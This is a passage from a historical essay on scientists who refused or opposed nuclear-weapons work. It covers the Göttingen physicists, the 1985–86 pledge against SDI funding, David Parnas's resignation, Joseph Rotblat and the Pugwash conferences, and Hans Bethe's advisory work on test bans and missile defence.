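The scientists may have included the promise never to build a bomb to bind themselves in case a later government changed its mind. Hahn, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had also belonged to the wartime German uranium project, and people had been asking since 1945 whether they would have built a bomb for Hitler. Promising never to build one for anybody was a way of starting again. An unkind critic could reply that they had not publicly refused to build a bomb under Hitler but were now refusing to build one for a democracy.

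The quarrel did not hurt Adenauer at the polls. In the election of 15 September, his Christian Democrats increased their share of the vote from 45.2 to 50.2 per cent and won 270 of the 497 seats, an absolute majority. The Social Democrats, who opposed atomic arms for the Bundeswehr, gained three points but reached only 31.8 per cent. People vote on many issues, so the result does not show that they rejected the physicists, but it left Adenauer free to go ahead. In March 1958 the Bundestag approved arming the Bundeswehr with the most modern weapons, which everyone understood to include nuclear ones. The United States kept control of the warheads. West Germany never built its own bomb, but this was due more to its promise of 1954 than to the declaration.

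### The pledge against Star Wars

Nobody had offered the eighteen the work they turned down, but in 1985 the Pentagon was offering academics in the United States money to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which almost everyone called Star Wars. This research programme followed President Reagan's 1983 call for scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". It covered sensors, computers and new weapons to shoot down missiles, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

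In the spring of 1985 the SDI office began recruiting at universities. About 3,000 researchers inquired, and the office told others that the response had been "immediate and overwhelming". Two groups of physicists set out to show otherwise. Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a petition with David Wright, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois. The two groups then organized a national pledge together.

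Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, reprints the whole pledge. The signatories argued that no defence could reliably protect the American population, and that a partial one would make the Soviet Union build more missiles. They also feared that SDI money would bring secrecy into universities. They argued that a researcher who took the money would lend the programme his university's name, whatever he privately thought of it, and that officials wanted respected names to win over Congress. The signatories therefore promised not to seek or accept SDI funds, and said openly that they hoped to persuade the public and Congress.

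Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. Kogut said 57 per cent had signed at the twenty leading departments. Physics Today had reported the previous autumn that 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois had signed by the end of September. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut later claimed nearly 7,000 signatories, including 21 Nobel laureates.

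Some people who signed stood to lose research money, though nobody had to give up a job. In *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, a newspaper report, the Princeton physicist Elliott Lieb said that refusing the funds would probably hurt those who did so. His colleague Peter Meyers added that the military was "where the money is these days". Donald Hicks, an under-secretary of defence, told senators that he was not particularly interested in funding even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims. That gave physicists with ordinary Navy grants some reason to hesitate before signing.

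The pledge went further than most physicists would have gone. A polling firm working for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They thought the programme was a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, but they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent. The pledge asked university scientists to turn down that research.

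### David Parnas's resignation

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, refused SDI work after he had joined. He had worked for the US Navy since the early 1970s and had helped write the weapons software for a fighter-bomber. In 1985 the SDI office put him on a panel that paid $1,000 a day to study the computers that would manage a battle against incoming missiles. Parnas went to the first meeting, wrote eight short essays about the problems, and sent them in with his resignation on 28 June. He was the first scientist hired by the SDI office known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*.

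Parnas (1985) began *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Engineers can describe an analogue device, such as an amplifier, with continuous functions, so they know that a small change in input will cause only a small change in output. A large program lacks this continuity, so one wrong detail can have almost any effect, and it has too many separate states for anyone to test them all. In practice, programmers make software reliable by correcting the errors that appear when people use it. Parnas had seen this himself. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam drove trucks with debugging notes on the walls.

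A missile defence would not allow any of this. Programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet warheads and decoys, and the Soviet Union could change both on the day of the attack. The computers would have to keep working together while the enemy destroyed some of them, and meet strict deadlines under an unpredictable load. Nobody could rehearse the battle realistically, and it would be over before anyone could find and fix a fault. The program would also be larger than any yet written. Parnas concluded in the essays that nobody could ever be confident that it would work, though he did not claim to have proved that it would fail. That was enough to defeat Reagan's purpose, since a country that can't trust its defence will not give up its missiles.

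Commander James Offutt of the SDI office answered in the *New York Times* that current ways of writing programs would probably not be reliable enough, but that the purpose of the research was to find better ones. He also expected computer simulation to provide realistic tests (Mohr, 1985, *SCIENTIST QUITS ANTIMISSILE PANEL, SAYING TASK IS IMPOSSIBLE*). The rest of the panel, which reported as the Eastport Study Group (1986), judged the software feasible. Parnas had warned Offutt that he would easily find experts to disagree, because many of them saw the programme as a "pot of gold". That may have been true of some, but it doesn't refute them. Parnas made a better reply when he asked how anyone could simulate an attack whose details only the attacker knew.

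Newspapers in North America and Europe covered the resignation, and in December Parnas repeated his case to a congressional committee, as Gordon (1985) reported in *SCIENTIST ASSAILS 'STAR WARS' PLAN*. He was an awkward opponent for the Pentagon because he did not object to weapons in general, avoided politics, and had written the sort of software he was talking about. He lost surprisingly little by resigning. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he said he had expected to lose all his military contracts at once but had not.

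Other, less well-known people suffered greater consequences. Ruquist (1988), in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars--And A Good Job*, described resigning from a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme in public. He wrote that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career.

### The charge of posturing

When people give up little by refusing, others suspect that they are mainly pleasing themselves. James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, came close to saying this about the pledge in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. He predicted that it would have no impact whatsoever, because the vast majority of signatories worked in fields unrelated to missile defence. A colleague said the office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of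 them. Gronlund conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

This is a very strong argument about labour, since the office already had far more willing researchers than it could pay. But the signatories mainly wanted to withhold their endorsement, so it mattered little whether a Nobel laureate in particle theory would ever have applied for a grant. Once he had signed, officials could not cite him as a supporter. The weakness of such a signature is that Congress could learn his opinion from it but not how strongly he held it.

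*Physics Today* asked Sheldon Glashow, one of the laureates who signed, whether the petitions were a little moralistic. He replied that physicists felt the idea of a foolproof defence insulted their scientific judgement more than their moral sense. *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton's study of the boycott, examines how its organisers moved between scientific and political language in this way. *Physics Today* also quoted a scientist who said it would be dishonest to use scientific credentials to take a position on a programme without having studied it. Few of the 6,500 signatories could have claimed to know the subject as well as Parnas did.

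Ionson thought the pledge was too weak to matter, but Ruina argued in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* that it could do harm. Though deeply worried about SDI himself, he thought that colleagues who judged each other's sponsors as well as each other's results would damage the university. Both could have been right, because a theorist who gave up almost nothing by signing could still make life uncomfortable for a young engineer in the same building who needed the money. Cornell's vice-president for research saw no real threat to anyone who wanted to do SDI work, and noted that some opponents had first wanted to ban it from the campus and then backed off.

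The charge of posturing fits the Göttingen signatories better, because they withheld nothing that Adenauer wanted. It doesn't fit Joliot-Curie at all, because he lost the most of anyone discussed here. He claimed to speak for progressive scientists, but no group of colleagues signed with him. Eighteen people joined in at Göttingen and about 6,500 in America, and each of them gave up far less than he did, probably because an organiser who wants thousands of signatures can only ask for what thousands of people are willing to give up.

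Political independence seems to have mattered more than sacrifice for reaching people who did not already agree. Bidault could dismiss Joliot-Curie as a party man, but Adenauer felt he had to invite the Göttingen physicists in. Of the physicists in the random poll, 47 per cent approved of Reagan's performance as president and 50 per cent did not, so opposition to SDI was not simply opposition to him. Parnas was the hardest to dismiss as politically motivated, because he had spent fourteen years helping the American military.

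### What Congress did

Only the American government moved in the direction the refusers wanted. The administration asked for about $5.3 billion for SDI in fiscal year 1987. In August 1986, the House voted 239 to 176 to allow $3.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Cut 'Star Wars' Funds* (1986). The final figure was $3.5 billion. Physics Today reported that the head of the programme had warned months earlier that a cut of even $1 billion would delay the decision on whether to build a defence.

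Kogut claimed that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members of Congress, but nobody seems to have measured its effect, which was probably small. Congress had already cut $400 million from the request in 1984, before there was any pledge. Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, polled its members in 1986 and found that even many of the most conservative thought SDI too expensive at a time of large deficits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Funds in Deep Trouble, Rep. Aspin Warns*. The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* that January had also hurt SDI's prospects. The $3.5 billion was still more than SDI had received the year before.

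Public opinion hardly changed. In January 1985, 62 per cent of Americans told pollsters from CBS and the *New York Times* that a Star Wars system could work. In November, after Parnas's resignation and months of petitions, 58 per cent still thought so.

The scientists with the most direct connection to the vote in Congress had not refused any work. Physicists at government and industrial laboratories seldom chose where their money came from, so for some of them taking the pledge would have meant promising to resign. Instead, they wrote an open letter asking Congress to keep SDI to the scale of exploratory research. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun* reports that more than 1,600 people signed it, many of them working on SDI at the time. In June 1986 the scientists presented the letter at a news conference sponsored by two senators, one from each party, who had assembled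 48 senators to demand a smaller SDI budget.

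## Did Rotblat's departure give Pugwash its credibility?

Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos probably added very little to Pugwash's credibility, at least during the most dangerous years of the Cold War. By the early 1960s governments in East and West took the conferences seriously enough to send people to them, and hardly anyone who attended can have known why he had left the bomb project, because he did not publish his reasons until 1985. After that the story greatly improved his own reputation, and some admirers now tell it as if Pugwash had grown out of his departure.

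### How Rotblat became known

After Hiroshima, Rotblat proposed that scientists temporarily stop nuclear weapons research. According to *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), an admiring biography, left-wing physicists, including Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell, opposed the idea most harshly. They objected that the United States would have a monopoly and dictate terms until the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

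Rotblat then helped to found the Atomic Scientists' Association, whose travelling exhibition, the Atom Train, toured Britain in the winter of 1947–48. Visitors learned about nuclear electricity and medicine as well as Hiroshima. Cathcart (1995), in *Quiet anti-nuclear crusader who made the world listen*, reports that the exhibition ended with the question "Which will it be?" The prime minister, Clement Attlee, objected strongly to plans for government cooperation with the train and turned down Rotblat's invitation to visit it.

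Rotblat gained a much larger audience after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini atoll in the Pacific in March 1954. The bomb was far more powerful than its designers had expected, and radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. The BBC invited Rotblat onto its current-affairs programme *Panorama* to explain how the new weapon differed from the first atomic bombs. According to Brown, his explanation impressed the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who also spoke on the programme, and the two became close friends.

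A few months later, at a conference on radiation biology, Rotblat met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust from the boat. About 60 per cent of the dust was isotopes of rare-earth elements. These come from splitting uranium, not from fusing hydrogen, so Rotblat concluded that most of the bomb's energy had come from fission. The bomb must have had a third stage, in which neutrons from the fusion split more uranium. Such a bomb spreads far more radioactive material than the public had heard about, and Rotblat realised that he had underestimated the amount by orders of magnitude on television.

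He wrote this up in a report, which became public despite official opposition. Milne and Hinde, in *The Manhattan Project Scientist Who Quit*, credit the episode with making him an international figure. The report also alarmed the British government, which was secretly deciding to build its own hydrogen bomb. Brown writes that the government feared the Americans would see it as another breach of security by a physicist from the Manhattan Project. Rotblat had used no inside knowledge, but officials were worried that he had been at Los Alamos at all, and his early departure did not reassure them.

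By then he was already planning an international conference of scientists with Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the Franck Report. Rotblat (2001) recalled in *Physics Today* that the two had worked out an agenda by 1955. He still credited Russell with starting Pugwash, which seems right, because Russell could recruit famous people.

At the end of 1954, Russell gave a radio address on the danger of the hydrogen bomb, then looked for eminent people to sign a statement. Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died, and the letter with his signature reached Russell at a Paris hotel. Rotblat remembered that Russell wanted Nobel laureates but cared more about political balance. He wanted people from the left and the right, and since the communist countries had few laureates, he also invited Soviet scientists without the prize.

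Russell read out the statement, now called the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, in London on 9 July 1955. It asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Nine of the eleven signatories had won Nobel Prizes (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*). The other two were Rotblat and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld. Russell relied on Rotblat to answer questions from the press, which required someone who understood both bombs and radiation.

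The conference took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Twenty-two scientists came, including four from the Soviet Union.

### How the meetings worked

That December, Russell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch, Powell and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn formed a Continuing Committee. It chose the meetings' subjects, locations and, above all, guests, who could attend only by invitation. Rotblat served as secretary general from 1959 to 1973 and did much of the work from his office at St Bartholomew's Hospital.

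A conference usually lasted three to five days and took place in a good hotel. Participants circulated their papers in advance and then argued about them around a table, agreeing not to reveal outside who had said what. The organisers set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged banquets, picnics, concerts and walks on the beach, because a delegate who stuck to his government's position at the table might be franker away from it. They kept the press out and afterwards published a statement that Cathcart calls bland and worthy, while confidential reports went to presidents and prime ministers.

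Rotblat liked to say that scientists came to the Pugwash conferences "representing nobody but ourselves". Kraft and Sachse regard this as one of the organisation's myths, along with the idea that scientists share a language that lets them put aside national loyalties. Delegates postured along bloc lines at every meeting. Kraft and Sachse still think the myths were indispensable, because they gave scientists a reason to attend, and to keep attending when relations between their governments were at their worst.

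Officials' view of Pugwash depended more on who attended than on Rotblat's departure. The leading Soviet members, such as Skobel'tsyn and the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had no such links in London or Washington, where officials were suspicious of them, so the organisers deliberately invited Western scientists with friends in government and included people from both left and right. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped to prepare the first conference, stepped back because he feared his politics would damage its reputation.

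Pugwash mostly left public moral appeals to others. Rotblat also co-founded the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and Russell was its president. *Joseph Rotblat* explains that Russell wanted to keep the two organisations apart, with the campaign taking public positions and Pugwash working in private. A story about a scientist who had followed his conscience would have suited the campaign, but it would have been of little use in a closed session on how to verify a test ban.

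By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one Pugwash conference, yet Pugwash remained obscure. In September 1972 a speaker in the House of Lords said he had been trying to find out how it got its name. The Lord Chancellor explained that Pugwash was "a humble hamlet in Canada".

### Why governments put up with it

British officials at first thought the Pugwash conferences little better than "Communist front gatherings". The historian Lawrence Wittner uses formerly secret government files to trace how their view changed in *The Political Rehabilitation of Joseph Rotblat*, published by History News Network. In 1958 Rotblat asked John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to suggest people to invite. Cockcroft and the Foreign Office used the request to send a firm supporter of government policy. By January 1962 a defence ministry official was calling Pugwash "a very respectable organization".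 The Home Office still considered it "a dirty word", and the Foreign Office replied that it now had "official blessing".

The Foreign Office's reasons were practical. It thought British scientists could educate Soviet experts, might bring home useful ideas, and were unlikely to suggest anything embarrassing. It also thought such a conference might prepare the way for any eventual breakthrough.

Officials also tried to take over Pugwash. They hoped the Royal Society would sponsor the British participants and the existing committee would then close down. Rotblat resisted the topics and extra officials they proposed, and in October 1963 one official complained that he was "no doubt jealous of his independence and scientific integrity". The officials who dealt with him found this independence a nuisance and wanted somebody else to organise the British delegation, though a reader might connect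 it with his decision to leave Los Alamos.

The suspicion lasted longer in Washington. According to Paul Rubinson's chapter in the volume by Kraft and Sachse, McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, refused in 1964 to have the president send a greeting to that year's conference, although Johnson's predecessor had sent one. American members took this as a warning. Bernard Feld, a physicist who later succeeded Rotblat as secretary general, wrote that at the next meeting he had adopted "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would have, because he felt people in Washington were treating it as a test. The organisation depended on access, and Feld was prepared to moderate his views to keep it.

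The Soviet Foreign Ministry also had doubts about Pugwash. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked in the Russian archives and wrote the same volume's closing commentary, found that in the early years the ministry much preferred openly pro-communist organisations. Nikita Khrushchev eventually overruled it. He had met and corresponded with Leo Szilard, who convinced him that Pugwash was worth supporting. Another contributor, Doubravka Olšáková, argues from Czech records that Pugwash then became the Soviet leaders' preferred way to promote their peace proposals. Fabian Lüscher shows that this put the Soviet scientists in an awkward position, because they had to seem independent enough for Western colleagues to trust them while repeating enough official policy for the party to let them continue.

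The charge that Pugwash served Soviet ends had some basis, since Moscow chose its own delegates and used the conferences to publicise its views. A US Senate subcommittee called Pugwash a communist front in 1961, and Evangelista notes that the label still stuck when it received the Nobel Prize in 1995. But Moscow did not control Pugwash, as it would have controlled a front. Britons and Americans sat on the committee with Soviet members from the start, and Khrushchev's own diplomats would have preferred a more obedient organisation. The British government, much like Khrushchev, concluded that the meetings were worth having if the right people went. Both governments believed they were benefiting from Pugwash, and they were probably right.

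### What Pugwash did for the treaties

Estimates of what the Pugwash conferences achieved vary widely. *Joseph Rotblat* lists the 1963 test ban and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty among their achievements and credits Rotblat himself. According to Times Higher Education's *A disarming chap*, Rotblat made the more modest claim that Pugwash had contributed to both treaties and to the agreements on biological and chemical weapons. Evangelista complains that many of his fellow contributors hardly discuss whether Pugwash affected war and peace, though it existed because of the danger of nuclear war.

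Wittner writes in History News Network that the Pugwash conferences played a key part in bringing about the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He says the British government had no doubt of this. In 1964 the government made Rotblat a Commander of the British Empire for organising the conferences.

An honour of this kind shows that officials were grateful, but it is weak evidence about what caused a treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which frightened both superpowers, is an obvious rival explanation. Evangelista places the treaty among several modest steps that followed the crisis, such as the emergency "hot line" between Washington and Moscow. The treaty also left out underground tests, which are the hardest to detect, and so avoided the problem on which scientists could have helped most. Carola Sachse considers whether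 the negotiations might have gone faster if a Pugwash meeting planned for Moscow in April 1960 had taken place on time, but nobody can test that possibility.

The evidence that Pugwash influenced the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is weaker. In that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and countries with them promised to negotiate disarmament. Kraft and Sachse quote Kai-Henrik Barth, who thinks that Pugwash generated ideas that shaped policy on both this treaty and the test ban. Cathcart writes only that people often say Pugwash meetings laid the basis for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

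Alison Kraft's research on Germany comes closest to explaining how Pugwash could have influenced the treaty. In 1962 NATO's travel restrictions kept East German scientists away from the Pugwash conference in London. They began corresponding with West German colleagues as a result, and the exchange led to a Pugwash study group on European security. Whether West Germany might ever acquire nuclear weapons was one of the main questions behind the treaty, so these contacts may have been useful. But the study group's existence doesn't show that it influenced the treaty, and Kraft's case concerns European security more broadly.

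Pugwash's strongest claim to influence is on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. The case for the treaty was that a defence makes the other side build more missiles, an argument the Star Wars pledge later repeated. Physicists could explain this to each other without negotiating anything, and the Soviet participants could take it directly to their leaders. Bernd Kubbig, who studied the treaty in detail, calls the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers".

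Even here, their contribution is difficult to isolate. Kubbig's study also covers a separate Soviet-American study group. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* examines missile defence alongside nuclear testing and conventional forces, and devotes part of its account to scientists outside Pugwash, doctors, peace researchers and women's groups. The political scientist Emanuel Adler compared Pugwash to a switchboard. The comparison is good, but it implies a modest role, since switchboard operators connect callers without deciding what they say.

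All three treaties were in place by 1972, so any contribution Pugwash made to them came more than a decade before Rotblat published his reasons for leaving Los Alamos.

### Who knew why he had left?

Captain de Silva had forbidden Rotblat to explain why he was leaving, and his colleagues believed he was going home because of his wife. Wellerstein wrote in 2012 that the true story apparently didn't become public until 1985. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced Rotblat's article that year by saying that he "tells for the first time why he decided to leave".

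Greg Mitchell was then editing *Nuclear Times*, the leading antinuclear magazine in the United States, and his job was to know who was who in the movement. In *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle*, he remembers being startled by the article when the issue reached him. He had never heard the story or heard of Rotblat, who had run Pugwash for fourteen years. If the resignation had been giving Pugwash moral authority with the American public, Mitchell would surely have noticed.

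Wellerstein was wise to write "apparently", though, because the physicist Freeman Dyson told the modern version of the story three years before Rotblat told it himself. In *Bombs and Poetry*, a series of public lectures at Oxford in May 1982, Dyson (1982) asked why the scientists at Los Alamos had not stopped when Germany surrendered, and answered that "only one man paused". He named Rotblat, said that he had resigned "to his everlasting credit", and in the next sentence said that Rotblat had gone on to help Russell launch Pugwash.

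Dyson wrongly dated Rotblat's departure to 9 May 1945, more than four months too late, which suggests that he was repeating something he had heard from other physicists. So the story was circulating by 1982, at least in a simplified form, and may have been for years.

It is hard to say when people first learned why Rotblat had left. According to The Men Who Said No, a campaigning website, he kept quiet when he returned to Liverpool but could not remain silent after Hiroshima. This could mean that he began telling people why he had left, or only that he began to speak against the bomb. His own article contains a better clue. He wrote that he had learned why other scientists stayed at Los Alamos partly from "much later" conversations, and that he met colleagues from the Manhattan Project again at Pugwash. It would have been odd not to explain his own departure in such conversations. Rudolf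 Peierls, who had been at Los Alamos and joined the Continuing Committee in the early 1960s, may well have known the reason.

Rotblat may also have confided in Topchiev, who became a friend, though this is a guess. A Soviet scientist would probably have liked to hear that Rotblat was shocked when Groves talked of subduing the Soviets. But even if a dozen physicists knew the story, that cannot explain why the Foreign Office or Khrushchev changed their minds.

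The founders of Pugwash also did not need the story of Rotblat's resignation to trust each other. Kraft and Sachse point to what they had in common. Many were about the same age and had made their careers in physics in the 1930s, and all had lived through the war. They were middle-class people at home in the same scientific circles. The other Manhattan Project veterans among them had not resigned as Rotblat had, and some might have taken his resignation as a reproach.

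American security officials knew that Rotblat had left, but this did not improve their opinion of him. According to the Nuclear Museum, the United States did not let him back in until 1964 because he had been accused of spying for the Soviet Union. That date is hard to reconcile with his recollections of the Pugwash conference in Vermont in September 1961, unless he was relying on what others told him or had permission for a single visit. But the accusation clearly affected him for a long time.

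Publishing the story in the early years would therefore have been risky. The Senate subcommittee that called Pugwash a communist front in 1961 would have welcomed the news that one of Pugwash's chief organisers had left the American bomb project, that Groves's remark about the Soviets had upset him, and that Los Alamos had kept a file on him as a suspected spy. The file was worthless, but that would have made no difference. Rotblat could have told the story in the histories of Pugwash he wrote, which appeared in 1962, 1967 and 1972. His silence is understandable, quite apart from any promise he had made to de Silva.

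In those years Rotblat was praised for his later work rather than his departure. Russell, who died in 1970, wrote in his autobiography that if the evils Rotblat was fighting ever disappeared, his name should "stand very high indeed among the heroes". Milne and Hinde quote this as a tribute to Rotblat's work for disarmament. His British honour of 1964 was for organising conferences.

### The resignation after 1985

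The 1985 article did not make Rotblat famous straight away. When the Nobel Committee announced on 13 October 1995 that he and Pugwash would share the Peace Prize, Cathcart wrote that Rotblat had hardly been well known even in Britain, where the name Pugwash was likely only to raise a laugh. In the ten years after the article was published, the story had not spread far beyond people who already cared about nuclear weapons. The prize probably publicized his resignation more than the resignation had helped win the prize.

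The official citation, quoted in Physics World's *Joseph Rotblat dies*, supports this. The committee honoured the winners for trying to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics and eventually to get rid of them. That describes four decades of work by Pugwash and its leader, and it makes sense without any reference to Rotblat's departure in 1944.

Members of the committee may still have admired the resignation, and it could have encouraged them to name Rotblat as well as Pugwash. Supporters had twice nominated Pugwash for the prize without success in the 1960s, when Rotblat's story was unknown. But by 1995 the Cold War had also ended, fifty years had passed since Hiroshima, and France was angering much of the world by testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific. These changes seem enough to explain why the committee looked more kindly on Pugwash than it had thirty years earlier.

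In his Nobel lecture, Rotblat asked whether any scientist should work on weapons of mass destruction. He could have answered with his own example, but he instead read out a recent statement in which Hans Bethe called on scientists everywhere to stop. He introduced Bethe as the most senior surviving member of the Manhattan Project. He may have done this out of modesty, or because he thought his audience would take the point better from someone who had stayed to the end. He went on to recommend an oath for young scientists and said that "whistle-blowing" should become part of their ethos, though it might bring reprisals. He pleaded for Mordechai Vanunu, then in prison for revealing Israel's nuclear secrets, but did not mention his own file at Los Alamos at that point.

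In a newspaper article, Cathcart called Los Alamos the pivotal moment of Rotblat's life and wrote that he demanded to leave as soon as Germany was defeated. Physics World's 2005 obituary opened by calling him the only physicist to resign from the Manhattan Project, and it also dated the resignation after the German surrender. Rotblat had in fact left before the surrender. Dyson made the same mistake in 1982, before Rotblat had published his account, but Cathcart and Physics World could have consulted it. The later date makes a simpler story, in which the scientist stops work when the enemy surrenders. Some of the people who admired Rotblat's decision seem not to have read his account of it.

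By the time Rotblat died, his resignation had become the first thing people mentioned about him. Holdren's obituary in *Science* put it before the Nobel Prize. British Pugwash's *The Life and Work of Prof Joseph Rotblat* tells readers who have seen the film *Oppenheimer* but may not have heard of him that he was the only wartime scientist to walk away for moral reasons. It mentions in the next sentence that he helped create Pugwash. Readers who learn of Pugwash this way may well think better of it because of what he did in 1944. His departure therefore does lend Pugwash some moral authority today, but that authority came too late to help in the years when the organisation had most influence.

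Even then, Pugwash argued as it had before. A few weeks before the prize, its British branch published a report on whether Britain needed nuclear weapons, by Rotblat, Peierls and Sebastian Pease, a former head of the country's fusion laboratory. In the same article that described the resignation, Cathcart found the report dispassionate, convincing and "never moral in its approach", and he thought the three men's scientific credentials meant no one could lightly dismiss it.

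Campaigners tried to use Rotblat's example on the people it might have affected most. In July 2005, less than two months before he died, he sent a message to Los Alamos for the anniversary of the Trinity test. Rotblat wrote that the vast majority of scientists in the weapons laboratories had come for "rapid advancement and unlimited opportunity", and he again quoted Bethe's appeal. The organisers added a note telling the story of his resignation and explained how the message had come about. Two years earlier, in Geneva, Pamela Meidell had told him that she once described his departure on New Mexico public radio and asked any nuclear scientist listening to follow him. Rotblat was very eager to know whether anyone had responded, but she didn't know.

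## Did weapon builders who turned critic carry more weight?

In his Nobel lecture, and again in his last message to Los Alamos, Rotblat quoted Hans Bethe's appeal to scientists to stop weapons work. Bethe had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, so nobody could claim he didn't understand nuclear weapons. Andrei Sakharov in the Soviet Union and Herbert York in the United States also helped to develop the hydrogen bomb and later tried to restrain nuclear weapons. Bethe and Sakharov probably did more to change government policy than any scientist who abstained. This was partly because they had built the weapons, but it mattered at least as much that they still held official posts and that somebody in power wanted their advice.

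### Bethe and the test ban

Bethe joined the government's science advisory committee in 1956, at Isidor Rabi's invitation. In Weiner's interview *Hans Bethe* (1972), he recalled that the committee could investigate the most secret parts of the Defense Department but that hardly anyone paid attention to its findings. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower met with the advisers for an hour. Rabi asked for about five changes in how the government organised science, and Eisenhower granted them all. The group became the President's Science Advisory Committee. Bethe's knowledge of weapons had not changed, but the president now wanted advice from people like him.

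Bethe proposed a study of a nuclear test ban at the end of 1957 and chaired the interagency group that carried it out, according to Garwin and Gottfried's *Hans in War and Peace* (2005). He was well prepared because he already sat on a secret panel that worked out the size and approximate design of Soviet bombs from the evidence each test left behind, so he knew that the United States could detect all but the smallest explosions fairly easily. The members from Los Alamos mostly favoured a ban, while those from Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory, mostly opposed it. Two members from the Defense Department seemed to agree with the report but then would not sign it. The group kept its summary to a page and a half because it had heard that Eisenhower would never read more than a page.

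In April 1958, soon after the group finished its study, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed that both sides stop testing. Eisenhower could respond by offering technical talks because the study already existed. Experts from East and West met in Geneva for about ten weeks that summer and agreed that a test ban could be monitored within certain limits. A moratorium followed in the autumn. Bethe called the timing an accident, but he had started the study himself, and no scientist who refused weapons work can point to a result as definite.

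Bethe did less well against people who knew as much as he did. Opponents of the test ban kept him off the American delegation in Geneva, so he went as an adviser. Edward Teller and his associates then found that setting off an underground explosion in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 70. Bethe was sceptical, but his own calculation showed that they were right in principle. At a congressional hearing in 1960 he tried to show that inspectors could still catch every important test, but his system needed 600 monitoring stations. The number made headlines and did his cause more harm than good. He told Weiner that he had not been firm enough in the discussions in Washington, and had conceded points that later turned out to be wrong.

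After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Bethe decided that the case for a test ban was lost inside the government and took it to the public. He wrote about twenty pages of background for the columnist Walter Lippmann, who liked them and arranged for the *Atlantic Monthly* to publish them under Bethe's name. This annoyed some military men, but Bethe stayed on the panel that analysed Soviet tests because it needed him. Garwin and Gottfried, who admired Bethe, admit that the 1963 test ban treaty did little to slow the arms race because it still allowed underground tests. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty even helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

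### Bethe against missile defence

In 1967 President Johnson decided to build a missile defence system called Sentinel. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, understood that it would probably make the arms race worse. The Soviets had put a similar system around Moscow, and the Americans had responded by aiming more missiles at the city. McNamara nevertheless presented Sentinel as a light defence against China, which would not have intercontinental missiles for another eleven years.

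Bethe had spent years on the science committee's missile defence panel and was also a paid consultant to Avco, which designed the shields that protect warheads re-entering the atmosphere. He had studied how incoming missiles could deceive a defence, and concluded that the defence would always be at a disadvantage because the attacker could use so many kinds of decoy. He and the physicist Richard Garwin published the argument in *Scientific American* in March 1968, after a security review. The Defense Department had held up an earlier talk by Bethe on the subject until three days before he was due to give it.

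Garwin and Gottfried call the article the basic document of the campaign against Sentinel. Garwin was judging his own work, but he and Bethe did testify to the responsible committees of both houses of Congress, and Bethe privately advised several senators. In March 1969 Bethe spoke to a packed high school hall in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He began, "I know you are against ABM, and I'm here to tell you why!" He was joking, but he could in fact give listeners who already opposed the system reasons that its supporters had to answer.

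The White House invited Bethe to dinner on the evening in March 1983 when President Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative. Bethe arrived from a briefing at Livermore on the X-ray laser, and Teller lobbied him for support. Bethe refused to go on television that night because he was not yet sure that the laser would fail. Soon afterwards he realised that X-rays travel only a short distance through air, so the laser could not reach a missile during its launch if the engines burned out before it left the atmosphere.

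In 1984 Bethe, Garwin, Kurt Gottfried and Henry Kendall published a report on space-based defences, and members of Congress held it up while questioning administration witnesses. The report greatly overestimated how many satellites a defence would need. Gottfried found the mistake, and the four disclosed it at once. A correct count still supported their conclusion that the Soviet Union could beat the system more cheaply than America could build it.

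### An appeal from the builders

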